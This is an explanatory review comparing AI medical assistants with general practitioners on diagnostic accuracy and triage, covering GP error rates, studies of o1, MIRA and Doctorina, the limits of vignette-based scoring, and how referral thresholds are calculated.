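# AI medical assistants and general practitioners: diagnostic accuracy, triage safety and clinician oversight

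## What general practitioners do, how often they err, and where AI could fit

AI medical assistants are programs that ask people about their symptoms, suggest what may be wrong and advise how soon to seek care. The current ones run on language models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn from very large amounts of text and answer in ordinary language. Much of this is work done by general practitioners (GPs), the doctors people see first, who treat undiagnosed problems of every kind. American studies call them primary care physicians. Hospitals and technology companies have begun to test these programs as aids for GPs, and members of the public already consult them without a doctor. How good the programs need to be depends partly on how good GPs are, which is hard to establish.

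### The first consultation

The Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP), the professional body for British GPs, writes their training curriculum. The current version (RCGP, 2025) starts from the history, which is the patient's account of the problem, drawn out by the doctor's questions. In this curriculum, a competent GP asks questions relevant to the problem and uses what the record and the patient's circumstances already show. Trainees who collect information by formula, or collect more than the problem requires, still have something to learn. Some answers are "red flags", signs of high risk that call for a prompt response. For example, coughing up blood is a red flag for lung cancer.

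The GP then examines the patient, using the history to decide what to check. The GP uses both to form a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the symptoms. GPs seldom write this list out in full, and each new answer or finding can reorder it.

The GP then has to order a test, prescribe something, wait, or refer the patient to a specialist. The RCGP wants GPs to order tests in steps, each building on what they already know, and accepts that doctor and patient may decide together to investigate no further for now. Referral also involves triage, which means deciding how urgently someone needs care and where they should get it. A patient with crushing chest pain needs an ambulance, while one with a stiff knee may do well with a routine appointment next month.

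Before a patient leaves, the GP should explain what should prompt them to come back, which British doctors call safety-netting. *Optimising GPs' communication of advice to facilitate patients' self-care and prompt follow-up* (Friedemann Smith, Lunn and colleagues, 2022) traces the term to Roger Neighbour, who in 1987 gave GPs three questions to ask themselves when they make a preliminary diagnosis: what they expect to happen if they are right, how they will know if they are wrong, and what they would do then. The GP then gives the patient practical advice, such as which symptoms to watch for and how many days to wait before seeking help. GPs do this inconsistently. Researchers have observed safety-netting in 65% of consultations in England and 90% in Scotland. *Safety-netting communication during telephone consultations* reports it in 58 of 96 recorded calls, although in all but four calls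 the GP either gave such advice or arranged follow-up.

### Why general practice is hard to score

Judging whether a diagnosis is correct requires a reference standard, such as the verdict of a panel of doctors or the diagnosis in the patient's record some weeks later. In general practice, there is often no definitive answer to compare against. Friedemann Smith and colleagues state that most consultations end without a definitive diagnosis. Estimates vary widely. In *Symptoms as the main problem* (Rosendal, Carlsen and Rask, 2016), 377 Danish GPs logged their patients on one working day. At the end of the visit, they could record only a symptom for 796 of the 2,286 patients analysed (35%), and for nearly half of those they expected that no disease would ever emerge. *Course of psychological symptoms and the initial management strategies in general practice* cites a Dutch figure of 58%, while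 *Symptomatic diagnoses in primary care* puts the share in Finland at about one diagnosis in eight. Differences in coding habits and definitions probably explain much of the variation.

Cough is a good example of what a GP faces. *Prevalence, aetiologies and prognosis of the symptom cough in primary care* (Bergmann, Haasenritter and colleagues, 2021) reviewed studies of people who saw a GP about a cough. In Western countries, respiratory infections accounted for 73% to 92% of cases, pneumonia for about 4% and suspected cancer for 0.2% to 1.8%. After four weeks, 79% of patients had recovered completely. The reviewers thought the diagnostic work-up in most of the studies was open to bias, so the diagnostic shares partly reflect GPs' opinions. A doctor who told every coughing patient that it was an infection would be right at least seven times in ten but would miss every cancer.

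Serious disease in its early stages tends to look like common, mild illness. *General practitioners' clinical decision-making in patients that could have cancer* describes a 62-year-old smoker with chronic lung disease who has been coughing up phlegm for two weeks and has a 3.6% chance of lung cancer. A GP who diagnoses a chest infection will very likely be correct. Yet NICE, the body that writes clinical guidelines for England, recommends urgent referral for suspected cancer once the risk passes 3%, so on that figure he qualifies for referral even though he probably does not have cancer. Even iron-deficiency anaemia, the most predictive of six alarm features according to *Concordance with urgent referral guidelines*, means cancer in only 13% of men over 60 with a low blood count. RCGP quotes Marinker, who wrote in 1989 that GPs must "tolerate uncertainty, explore probability and marginalise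 danger", whereas hospital specialists have to reduce uncertainty and avoid error.

Researchers often get round the missing answers by using vignettes, short written descriptions of patients for which the writer has set the correct answer in advance. They can then report top-k accuracy, the share of cases in which the correct diagnosis is among the first k on the list. The score depends on k. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI's lists with the diagnoses in real patients' records eight weeks after the visit. The correct diagnosis was somewhere on the list in 90% of cases and among the first three in 75%. Top-k accuracy also counts a missed cold the same as a missed cancer, and lengthening a list can raise the score but never lower it.

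Another weakness of vignettes is that the writer has already taken the history, decided which facts matter and left out most of what a real patient would say. *Comparing the diagnostic considerations between general practitioners with a special interest*, itself a vignette study, notes that its multiple-choice format may have led GPs to pick more tests than they would order in practice.

### How often GPs miss a diagnosis

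The most careful estimate for England comes from *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis* (Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues, 2021), which sampled 100 random face-to-face consultations with adults from 2013 and 2014 at each of 21 practices. Two trained GPs independently read each patient's notes from at least three months before the visit to nine months after it. They looked for missed diagnostic opportunities, meaning cases in which the available evidence would have allowed a correct or earlier diagnosis. After discussing the cases either of them had flagged, they agreed on a missed opportunity in 89 of 2,057 consultations, or 4.3%.

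That percentage depends on the denominator. In 42% of the consultations, neither reviewer saw any new diagnostic activity, and among the remainder the rate was 7.4%. The percentage also depends on the strength of evidence required, since the reviewers rated only 32 of the 89 cases, or 1.6% of all consultations, as likely or certain. They judged that 33 of the 89 had caused moderate or severe harm. The study excluded patients with less than nine months of follow-up, so it may have missed errors that led quickly to death.

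The reference standard was less reliable than the final figure suggests. Working alone, the two reviewers flagged 207 consultations between them, but both flagged the same one only 35 times. They resolved most of these disagreements through discussion, but they had initially disagreed despite being experienced GPs with training for the task and a year of notes to consult. Studies of AI that treat a physician panel's verdict as the truth have the same problem.

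In *The frequency of diagnostic errors in outpatient care*, Singh, Meyer and Thomas (2014) estimated that diagnostic errors affect 5.08% of US adults each year, or about 12 million people, which is the US figure people tend to quote. Most of the estimate is based on one year of primary care visits, 2006 to 2007, in two large health systems. A computer search found visits that were followed within 14 days by an unplanned hospital stay or an unscheduled return visit, and reviewers then read samples of the notes. They found errors in 20.9% of the sampled visits that preceded a hospital stay, 5.4% of those that preceded a return visit, and 2.1% of ordinary visits. Scaled up to all of the roughly 210,000 visits, these rates give 5,126 errors, or about 2.4% per visit.

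Four fifths of those estimated errors come from the ordinary visits, where the reviewers found 13 errors in 614 sets of notes. Each of the 13 therefore represents about 700,000 adults in the national total, so a few more or fewer would have changed that total by millions. Singh and colleagues think their figure is, if anything, too low, because notes do not record everything and their search was poor at catching slow or uncommon diseases.

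Depending on the definition and the denominator, GPs miss something they could have caught in between 2 and 7 of every 100 visits. This rate can't be compared directly with an AI's test score. The GP figure counts only avoidable misses across ordinary visits, many of which involve no new diagnosis, while a vignette study counts every miss, often on cases chosen for their difficulty. A model that names the right condition in 80% of vignettes therefore can't be said to err five times as often as a GP with a 4% error rate. A fair comparison has to test doctors and AI on the same cases.

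### Who the average GP is

GPs also differ widely in how they judge the same cases. Kostopoulou, Nurek and colleagues (2018), in *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners*, sent 44 vignettes of possible lung cancer to 216 English GPs and asked which patients they would refer urgently. Half of the patients had a high enough risk to need urgent referral. The GPs chose it for 46% of these patients and correctly decided against it for 77% of the others. Some GPs could hardly tell the two groups apart. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 4 is close to perfect, individual scores ranged from −0.28 to 1.91, with a mean of 0.77.

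*Disentangling the Relationship between Physician and Organizational Performance* (Kostopoulou, Nurek and Delaney, 2020) repeated the exercise with bowel cancer and 252 GPs. They referred 74% of the patients who needed it and held back only 54% of the rest. They referred more readily than the GPs in the first study but were no better at telling who needed referral. Among the 165 GPs who took part in both studies, those who referred readily for one cancer tended to do so for the other (a correlation of 0.39), but skill at telling who needed referral for one cancer did not predict the same skill for the other (0.01). Both studies judged referrals against a guideline's risk threshold, not against whether the patient had cancer, and gave the GPs only a few lines of text, so the scores measure how well doctors apply a rule to limited information.

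*Multiple perspectives on symptom interpretation in primary care research* mentions a tenfold difference between GPs in how they class symptoms as medically explained or unexplained.

"The average GP" should mean the typical performance of practising GPs in their usual conditions, where they have limited time but can read the patient's record, examine the patient and see them again the next week. In AI studies it tends to mean the average score of the doctors who took part, who are often volunteers. The Danish researchers invited 871 GPs, of whom 43% joined, and those with more than 20 years in practice were under-represented. For the lung cancer vignettes, Kostopoulou and colleagues wrote to GPs who had taken part in their earlier studies and paid participants £120. Volunteers may be keener and better informed than their colleagues, which would make the human score too high.

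Some studies use residents, doctors still training in their specialty. The study by Brodeur and colleagues used a mixture of senior physicians, nurse practitioners and residents at an academic practice in Boston, a very different setting from a two-doctor surgery in a small town. Including residents does not obviously lower the human score, since in the lung cancer vignettes GPs with up to ten years' experience told the cases apart better than those with 18 or more. Specialists bring a different bias because they are trained to rule conditions in or out among patients whom a GP has already filtered.

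The conditions of a test probably affect the results more than whether a GP or a language model takes it. A GP limited to typed messages cannot examine or see the patient or consult their record, whereas a language model loses little or nothing, because it normally works in text. When doctors do badly in such a test, the result fairly reflects their performance under those conditions but is a poor guide to general practice.

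### Four roles for AI

Interest in AI in general practice comes mostly from a shortage of GPs. *HRSA projects a 208,040-physician shortage by 2039* (Littrell, 2026) reports a US government projection that the supply of physicians will meet only 84% of demand, with family medicine among the specialties in shortest supply. *Low pay, too much paperwork among drivers of primary care physician shortage* (Roeder, 2026) describes how hard American patients already find it to get a new primary care doctor. Ireland gained 185 GPs in five years, according to The Irish Times' *GP numbers rise by just 185 in five years* (2026), while the country's Economic and Social Research Institute says the total must grow by a quarter over the next 15 years. An AI has to be about as good as a GP if the patient could see one the next morning, but a weaker program might still help patients who face a long wait or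 have no doctor, unless it sends so many worried people to GPs that waits grow longer.

AI could take on different amounts of the GP's work. At its least independent, it reads the GP's notes from a normal consultation and warns of possible mistakes. With a little more independence, it interviews the patient and briefs the clinician. Brodeur and colleagues tried this with 100 patients, who typed their answers to an AI up to five days before an urgent care appointment. The clinician then received the transcript and a summary with possible diagnoses. A physician watched every chat live and could stop it. A GP with such a briefing still examines the patient and makes the decisions, although the AI's questions have already influenced the patient's account. A more independent AI assesses the patient and proposes a diagnosis or plan, which a clinician must approve before it takes effect. The most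 independent AI advises the patient without a clinician.

An AI that checks notes or briefs the clinician complements a GP. The patient still sees a doctor, and any gain is a safer or quicker visit. An AI that advises patients without a clinician is a substitute for a GP. An AI whose advice a clinician signs off is also mostly a substitute, because the clinician may never speak to the patient, but a human still judges the result. The value of that review depends on whether the clinician thinks the case through again or simply approves it. Rules on who may practise medicine also limit all these uses.

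Even an AI that talks to the patient alone does not always replace a GP. Lin, in *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, written for the American Academy of Family Physicians, counts preparing questions for a doctor's visit among the sensible uses of a chatbot, and in that case the chatbot complements the doctor. Many other users would otherwise have typed their symptoms into a search engine. Matching a GP is much harder than doing better than a search engine, so a study showing that an AI beats a search engine does not show that it can match a GP.

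In the English record review by Cheraghi-Sohi and colleagues, problems in the encounter itself, such as the history, the examination or the choice of tests, contributed to 68% of missed opportunities. An AI interview could improve the history but could not include a physical examination. Poor follow-up and tracking of results contributed to 48%, and a program that reads the notes seems more likely to help with these than one that talks to the patient. Nearly three quarters of the cases involved two or more such failures, so fixing one would not necessarily have prevented the miss.

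### How a language model answers a medical question

A language model writes its answer one word or part of a word at a time. At each step it calculates how probable each possible next piece is, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it. The probabilities come from training. Developers first train the model to predict the next word across an enormous collection of text, including a great deal of medical writing, and then adjust it to give answers that people rate as helpful or that turn out to be correct. Many current models also write out reasoning before they reply, and some can search the web or read a patient's record. When a smoker types that they have had a cough for two weeks, the model produces the kind of reply that its training has made likely after those words, which is often what a good textbook would advise. It can do this without looking up a table of diseases or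 calculating the odds of cancer.

A chatbot's reply therefore depends heavily on what the person typed. Lin reports that in a British trial of three chatbots, slight changes in wording, or in which symptom the person stressed, often led to very different advice. Most chatbots also generate text with some randomness, so the same question can get different answers.

Researchers rarely test a model on its own. The Boston system, AMIE, ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro with no extra medical training. Its developers wrote instructions that guided it through five stages, from greeting the patient to ending the conversation, and had it keep a running summary, a working differential diagnosis and a list of missing information. In an ordinary chat window, without those instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro might well have produced fewer questions and a different list of possible diagnoses.

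A test result applies only to the model tested and the date of the test. Gemini 2.5 Pro's training data ends in January 2025, the clinic study ran from April to November of that year, and the paper came out in 2026. Companies release new models every few months, sometimes under the same product name, so by the time a study is published, most people have usually stopped using the model it tested. Newer models generally score higher, but a better average does not guarantee that a particular failure, such as sending an emergency home, has gone away, so each new model has to be tested for it. Human error rates also go out of date, though more slowly. The English rate comes from consultations in 2013 and 2014, and the American one from visits in 2006 and 2007.

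## Diagnosis on written cases: language models against physicians

Most comparisons of language models with doctors give both the same written case, either a vignette or a real patient's record, and score their answers by the same criteria. In the studies published in 2026, the models usually scored higher, sometimes by a wide margin. The margin depends on the scoring criteria and on which doctors took part. Few of the cases resemble those GPs usually see.

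### OpenAI's o1 on teaching cases and emergency records

The broadest of these studies, *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026), appeared in *Science* in April. It reports six experiments on OpenAI's o1 series, which works through a problem in writing before it answers. Five used written cases and o1-preview, a version from September 2024. Brodeur is also first author of the separate Boston clinic study of AMIE.

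The largest set was 143 clinicopathological conferences from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which an expert reasons through a difficult real case before learning the answer. Two hospital physicians judged that o1-preview listed the correct diagnosis in 78% of cases and ranked it first in 52%. An earlier study had collected doctors' answers for 101 of the cases, and on these o1-preview gave the correct diagnosis more often than the doctors did, both as its first choice and among its first ten.

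On 20 teaching cases, each split into four stages, markers scored how well each answer set out its reasoning. o1-preview earned full marks on 78 of 80 stages, and attending physicians (fully qualified hospital doctors) on 28 of 80. That scale rewards complete written explanations, which a language model produces easily and busy doctors rarely write. The share of dangerous, must-not-miss diagnoses included in the first list matters more to patients. o1-preview's median on that measure was 92%, but the researchers found no significant difference from attending physicians, residents or the older GPT-4. On six unpublished vignettes, o1-preview's median score was 97%, against 74% for generalist physicians using their usual reference sources. With only six cases, that difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

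The sixth experiment used 76 real patients, picked at random from the emergency department of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, a large teaching hospital in Boston. At each of three points in a patient's stay, the full version of o1 and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same text from the patient's record and each listed up to five diagnoses. Two other attending physicians marked the lists without knowing which came from a person, and they could seldom tell. A list passed if it contained the true diagnosis or something very close to it.

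| Point of care | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage on arrival | 67.1% | 55.3% | 50.0% |
| After the emergency physician's assessment | 72.4% | 61.8% | 52.6% |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% | 78.9% | 69.7% |

The model's lead was widest at triage, when the record contained the least information. In a sample of 76 patients, it led the better physician by nine patients at triage and two at admission, and the researchers found significant differences only at the first two points. The markers gave identical scores just 54% of the time. The comparison also included only two physicians, both internists commenting on a chart rather than emergency doctors treating a patient. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, objected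 to the press release's phrase about emergency room decisions because the task was to write a second opinion, "not real-time decision-making or patient management".

### MIRA, an agent that orders its own tests

In that experiment o1 read information that hospital staff had already collected, whereas a doctor also has to decide what to collect. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues built MIRA, a system that makes those decisions inside a simulated hospital record, and described it in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (*Nature*, June 2026).

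Each case begins with one line giving the patient's main symptom. At every turn MIRA, which runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, either writes a message to the patient or uses one of 11 tools. A second language model plays the patient and is instructed to answer only from the history in the real patient's notes. The tools let MIRA request a physical examination, choose among 246 laboratory tests, order a scan by type and body region, prescribe drugs and book operations. Software restricts it to valid options, so it cannot order a test that does not exist. Results come from the real patient's record and are added to the conversation, which MIRA uses to choose its next action. One tool, Plan, sends the whole conversation to o1-preview, which drafts the next steps. The case ends when MIRA admits the patient with a diagnosis, which the software forces after about 20 turns. In a typical appendicitis case,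 MIRA took a history, made a plan, asked for the examination findings, ordered blood tests and then imaging, started medication, requested surgery and admitted the patient.

The cases were 574 admissions to the same Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019, each with one of eight diagnoses, such as appendicitis, pneumonia or pancreatic cancer. For 311 of them, four board-certified physicians from a German university hospital worked in the same simulated record, each taking about a quarter of the patients. MIRA reached the recorded diagnosis in 87.8% of these cases and the physicians in 78.1%. A second group of four residents and two specialists scored 71.1%.

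Some of that gap probably comes from the interface. MIRA requested 51% of the blood tests in the original records, and the board-certified physicians requested 28%. The simulation had no ready-made panels, so a doctor who would normally order a full blood count with one click had to find its components in a long list of checkboxes. A program can request many items as easily as a few. One referee in *Nature*'s published *Peer Review File* described the task as "optimized for an AI agent not a human". The first version of the paper included only the mixed group of six doctors, whom the referees thought unrepresentative, and the published version adds the four board-certified physicians.

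Ferber and colleagues included only patients whose emergency department diagnosis matched the final one, so that the correct diagnosis could be made on the first day. This also excluded patients whom the emergency doctors had at first misdiagnosed, who would have benefited most from a second opinion.

A language model judged whether each diagnosis matched the record, and a physician who checked 200 of its judgments agreed with 96.5% of them. This is reassuring, because automated marking can be badly wrong. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), three leading models marked answers to the unpublished vignettes from the *Science* study and gave average marks of 57%, 59% and 74%.

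Newer models score somewhat higher on this kind of test. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) used a version of MIRA that *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* had adapted to run on a hospital's own computers. On 546 admissions with 12 diseases, Claude Sonnet 5 reached 91.7% accuracy and the Chinese model GLM-5 89.9%. Accuracy varied widely between diseases. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 99% of appendicitis cases but only 53% of the 21 pneumonia cases, and pneumonia is one of the few diseases on the list that GPs see regularly. Bao and colleagues took their physician figure, 77.6%, from the original MIRA cases and did not test doctors on the five added diseases, so the models' lead over doctors on the new set is uncertain.

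They also measured how much the tests contributed. Their own agent, which assigns a probability to each option on a fixed list instead of writing text, chose the correct diagnosis in 59.3% of cases from the history alone and in 86.5% after the full work-up. A GP often has to decide at a stage much closer to history alone, with a brief examination and perhaps a urine dipstick.

### The early differential

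In *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026) found the models weakest at that early stage. They tested 21 models, among them GPT-5, Claude 4.5 Opus, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Grok 4, on 29 vignettes from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. At each stage of a vignette, the model had to choose every correct option from a list. The questions covered which conditions could explain the symptoms (the differential diagnosis), which tests to order, the final diagnosis and the treatment. Medical students marked the replies. Every model named the final diagnosis correctly more than 90% of the time but failed the differential more than 80% of the time, according to *AI Remains Lacking in Clinical Reasoning Abilities* by Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where the researchers work.

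This seems to contradict the emergency experiment, in which o1 beat two physicians at triage, mostly because the two studies marked answers differently. In the *Science* study, a list of five diagnoses passed if any one was right or nearly right. Rao and colleagues gave full credit only if the model included every correct option and left out every wrong one. If a model judged each of ten options correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, it would get all ten right on only about 20% of questions (0.85¹⁰), though its answers would very often include the true diagnosis.

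The paper's statistical model of accuracy on individual questions supports this reading. It puts accuracy on differential questions about 21 percentage points below accuracy on final-diagnosis questions. That is a real weakness, but far smaller than the gap between failure rates of over 80% and under 10% suggests. Rao and colleagues attribute the failures to models settling too soon on a single answer. That may be true, but the failure rate alone cannot show it, because a list with one condition too many fails just like a list with one too few.

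They also left optional reasoning settings off, to compare the base models, while the *Science* study used a model known mainly for its reasoning. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear how much of the failure rate comes from a defect in the models and how much from the difficulty of writing a perfect list at the start of a case. In the emergency experiment, the two physicians also did much worse at triage than at admission, and the better one's score fell more than o1's.

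Still, the strict rule fails a list that omits a dangerous disease, whereas the lenient rule passes it if another entry is right. o1-preview had no significant advantage on must-not-miss diagnoses, which fits Rao and colleagues' concern better than the headline figures in *Science* do. Rao and colleagues' vignettes also supplied the next set of findings even when a model had failed the previous step, so the high final-diagnosis scores partly reflect information that a doctor with a poor differential might never have sought. MIRA had to request its own tests and still did well, but on a narrower range of diseases.

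### Cases from general practice

Few studies compare models with GPs on the sort of problem GPs see. The closest is a September paper from the company behind Doctorina, a medical chatbot for patients. Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, invented 150 primary-care cases in Polish. Each participant questioned a simulated patient by chat before giving a diagnosis and plan, so the test included taking a history. The physicians were five specialists and three residents in family or internal medicine, who took about 30 cases each. The middle column below counts answers that matched either the intended diagnosis or one on the case's list of reasonable alternatives. Physician reviewers rated the treatment plans, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale of 0 to 100.

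| | Intended diagnosis | Intended or listed alternative | Treatment plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 97.3% | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 91.3% | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.0% | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 82.0% | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 78.7% | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 85.0% | 61.2 |

Every model beat the physicians on the intended diagnosis, but the physicians overtook GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro on the looser measure, which also counted alternatives the case writers had accepted as reasonable. In 28% of cases, the physicians missed the intended diagnosis but named one of these alternatives. The writer of an invented case decides which of several plausible conditions is "the" diagnosis, so requiring that exact answer is a harsh test of a GP. The physicians' score fell from 64% on the simplest cases to 37% on the most complex, while Doctorina's stayed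 near 80%, but the samples were too small to confirm that the gap widened. Doctorina's makers wrote the paper, and reviewers marked the four general-purpose models in a separate round from the physicians, so small differences in the table mean little.

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) compared five models from 2025 with 51 Kenyan doctors on 507 vignettes, drawn from a collection that 145 nurses had written about their own patients. The models and doctors gave advice as if replying to a nurse, and six experienced family physicians rated it from 1 to 5 without knowing its source. The doctors averaged 2.58 for leaving out nothing critical, while the models averaged between 4.16 and 4.68. The doctors averaged 3.16 for limiting potential harm, while the models averaged 4.29 or more. The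 gap was smaller for fit with local conditions and almost disappeared for avoiding irrelevant material.

In this study, family physicians were the examiners. More than half of the doctors they examined had under a year's experience, as is common in Kenyan public clinics, and each wrote by hand for 10 to 15 minutes per case. The models were told to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines. The study therefore shows that a 2025 model gave fuller and safer written advice than a new graduate, but it gives little indication of how the models compare with an established GP. Such advice would still be valuable to a nurse in a rural clinic.

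The *Science* study also tested risk estimation, which GPs need whenever they apply a referral threshold. It used five primary-care scenarios in which 553 American clinicians had earlier estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test result. An expert panel had set the reference probabilities from published evidence. In general, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4, and the clinicians' estimates varied far more than either model's. After a test for poor blood supply to the heart, o1-preview's estimate was much closer to the reference than the clinicians' estimates were. The English lung and bowel cancer vignettes also showed how much GPs vary in this skill.

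Outside general practice, too, results depend on which physicians the models are compared with. Nkansah and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 83 studies that found no difference between generative AI and physicians overall, or non-expert physicians, but found AI worse than experts. Of those studies, 76% were judged to be at high risk of bias. *Performance evaluation of large language models in the diagnosis* reports that emergency physicians scored 77.5% on internal medicine cases and the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 scored 90.0%. In *Discrepancy between medical knowledge and clinical reasoning*, the models matched physicians at recalling facts about prenatal diagnosis, but the best of them trailed the department's chief physician by up to 25 points on questions built around a patient. A GP is a non-specialist on any single topic, so a model may beat GPs on a heart case while still trailing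 a cardiologist.

### Choosing a treatment

Earlier models outscored physicians by less on treatment than on diagnosis. On the unpublished diagnostic vignettes in the *Science* study, GPT-4 scored 92% and physicians scored 74%. Five other cases tested decisions about what to do next, using a marking scheme written by experts that awarded points for sensible tests, drugs and discussions with the patient. On these, GPT-4 scored 42%, physicians scored 34%, and physicians who could consult GPT-4 scored 41%. The newer o1-preview scored 89% on the same five cases.

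MIRA, too, did better than the doctors on treatment. For patients both had diagnosed correctly, its drug orders followed guidelines more often than the board-certified physicians' orders, by an average of 35 percentage points. It also requested 53.5% of the procedures the hospital had carried out, compared with 38.3% for the physicians. Its errors were mostly cautious. In a separate test with 80 constructed cases of pneumonia and pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung), it admitted every patient who needed admission and also about 9 of the 42 who could have gone home.

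Scores for treatment plans depend even more on presentation than diagnostic scores do. In the first version of the MIRA paper, the agent matched 94.6% of patients' existing medicines and the doctors 5.1%. One referee pointed out that the agent was told to list every drug, whereas the doctors could write "Continue home meds", which the marking counted as no match. The same effect may be present to a lesser degree in the other studies' treatment scores, since a model writes a complete plan every time and a doctor under time pressure leaves out what any colleague would assume.

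Doctors keep an advantage mainly over particular models. In the Polish cases, Gemini 3.1 Pro's treatment plans scored about the same as the physicians'. Reviewers rated 21% of Gemini's plans poor or very poor, compared with 26% of the physicians' and 5% of Claude Opus 5's. A correct diagnosis did not guarantee good management. In 23 cases Doctorina named the intended condition but its tests or treatment fell short of "good", and in 14 it named the wrong condition but still proposed good management. The second pattern resembles general practice, where GPs often treat patients safely before the diagnosis is clear.

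None of these tests checks how a plan works out in practice. A GP may choose a slightly inferior drug because the patient will actually take it, or wait three days because the patient lives near the surgery and will come back. Scoring against rubrics and guidelines gives little credit for such choices, so the written evidence cannot show whether doctors make them better than language models do.

### From written cases to the consulting room

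The writer of a case has already picked out the relevant facts, and Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues acknowledge that this may overstate how well models would do on messier data. MIRA's chat with a simulated patient restores only part of the difficulty. The simulated patient answered from a discharge summary, which a doctor wrote after the diagnosis was known, and gave consistent answers to reworded questions 99.4% of the time. Real patients can contradict themselves or mention the important symptom only as they are leaving. One referee thought the task was closer to extracting information than to discovering it, and recommended using trained patient actors, as AMIE's developers do.

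Published cases may also have been in the models' training data. *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the *Science* paper, compares o1-preview's results on journal cases from before and after October 2023, which it gives as the end of the model's training data. The model listed the correct diagnosis in 79.8% of the older cases and 73.5% of the newer ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Judging by the percentages, only about 34 cases were newer, too few to rule out a modest benefit from memory. The unpublished vignettes are less likely to have been in the training data, but there are only six. Rao and colleagues' vignettes are freely available online. Ferber and colleagues took their cases from a database open to registered researchers, and accept that their figure may be an upper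 bound.

The mix of patients is also wrong for general practice. Journals publish puzzling cases, and every patient in MIRA's main test was ill enough for a hospital bed. A test made up entirely of sick people cannot measure how often a model finds disease in healthy ones. Suppose a model flags 90% of patients with a serious disease and, wrongly, 10% of those without it. If half the patients in a test set have the disease, nine out of ten flags are correct. Among people with a cough, of whom perhaps one in a hundred has cancer, only about one flag in twelve would be correct, so the model would send eleven people for unnecessary investigation for every one who needed it.

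Lastly, the physicians and models in these studies don't examine patients. They read findings written up by a clinician who chose where to press and decided what counted as tender. In *Evaluation of large language models in a pulmonology outpatient clinic*, which followed 120 patients, the models received structured clinical data and chest X-rays, while the clinic's doctors saw the patients. The doctors' first diagnosis agreed with the reference diagnosis in 90.8% of cases, compared with 65.0% for ChatGPT-5.2 and 48.3% for Gemini 3 Flash. Physicians also made the reference diagnosis, so the doctors' figure partly measures agreement among colleagues, but the size of the gap suggests that the models lacked something the doctors gained by seeing the patients.

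The 76 emergency patients in the *Science* study are good evidence against the worries about memory, polished prose and exotic diseases. The researchers chose the patients at random and used the text of the hospital's records without tidying it. The records were private, so the model is very unlikely to have seen them in training. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) explains that the model had only the limited information available to the physicians at the time. This evidence makes it hard to argue that the models can only solve textbook puzzles.

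It does not answer the others. A triage nurse or doctor had already questioned each patient and written down what seemed relevant, so the model still received selected facts. All 76 patients have a score at admission, so the sample apparently includes nobody who went home, as most people who see a GP do. The two physicians had to work from the chart alone. The same design could work in general practice, with randomly chosen GP visits, the patient's own words from the booking form, and a reference diagnosis taken from the record months later.

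## Triage on written cases: missed emergencies and needless referrals

A GP can triage a patient without a diagnosis. For example, a GP who cannot tell whether chest pain comes from the heart or a strained muscle can still send the patient to hospital, because even a small chance of a heart attack justifies the trip. The right decision depends on how likely a serious illness is and how much harm each possible mistake would do. Under-triage means advising less urgent care than the patient needs, and over-triage means advising more. Researchers have reported that language models miss between none and about half of the emergencies in written cases. Much of this variation comes from which cases the researchers chose and how they scored the answers.

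### When to refer

Let p be the probability that a patient is seriously ill. If the patient turns out to be well, sending them to hospital wastes the journey, the wait, the tests and the staff's time. Call that cost C. If the patient turns out to be ill, keeping them at home does the harm that prompt care would have prevented. Call that harm H. On average, sending the patient costs (1 − p) × C and not sending them costs p × H. Sending is the better choice when

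p × H > (1 − p) × C, which is the same as p > C / (C + H).

If a miss is 99 times as bad as a needless referral, the threshold is 1/(1 + 99), or 1%. If a miss is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 10%. The formula also works in reverse, so NICE's 3% threshold for urgent cancer referral implies that a missed referral is about 32 times as bad as a needless one.

When few users are ill, even a good triage tool sends many people to hospital needlessly. In the earlier example of patients with a cough, 90% of the ill and 10% of the others were flagged, so only about one flag in twelve was correct. If 10,000 people consult a chatbot with the same rates and 100 of them have an emergency, it catches 90 emergencies, misses 10 and sends 990 people to hospital needlessly.

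That is worthwhile if a miss really is 99 times as bad as a needless referral. If each needless referral counts as 1 and each miss as 99, the chatbot's mistakes total 990 + 990 = 1,980. Referring everybody would give a total of 9,900, and so would referring nobody. A more cautious version that caught 95 emergencies but referred 20% of the other patients would do worse than the chatbot, with a total of 495 + 1,980 = 2,475, because each extra emergency it caught would take 198 more needless referrals.

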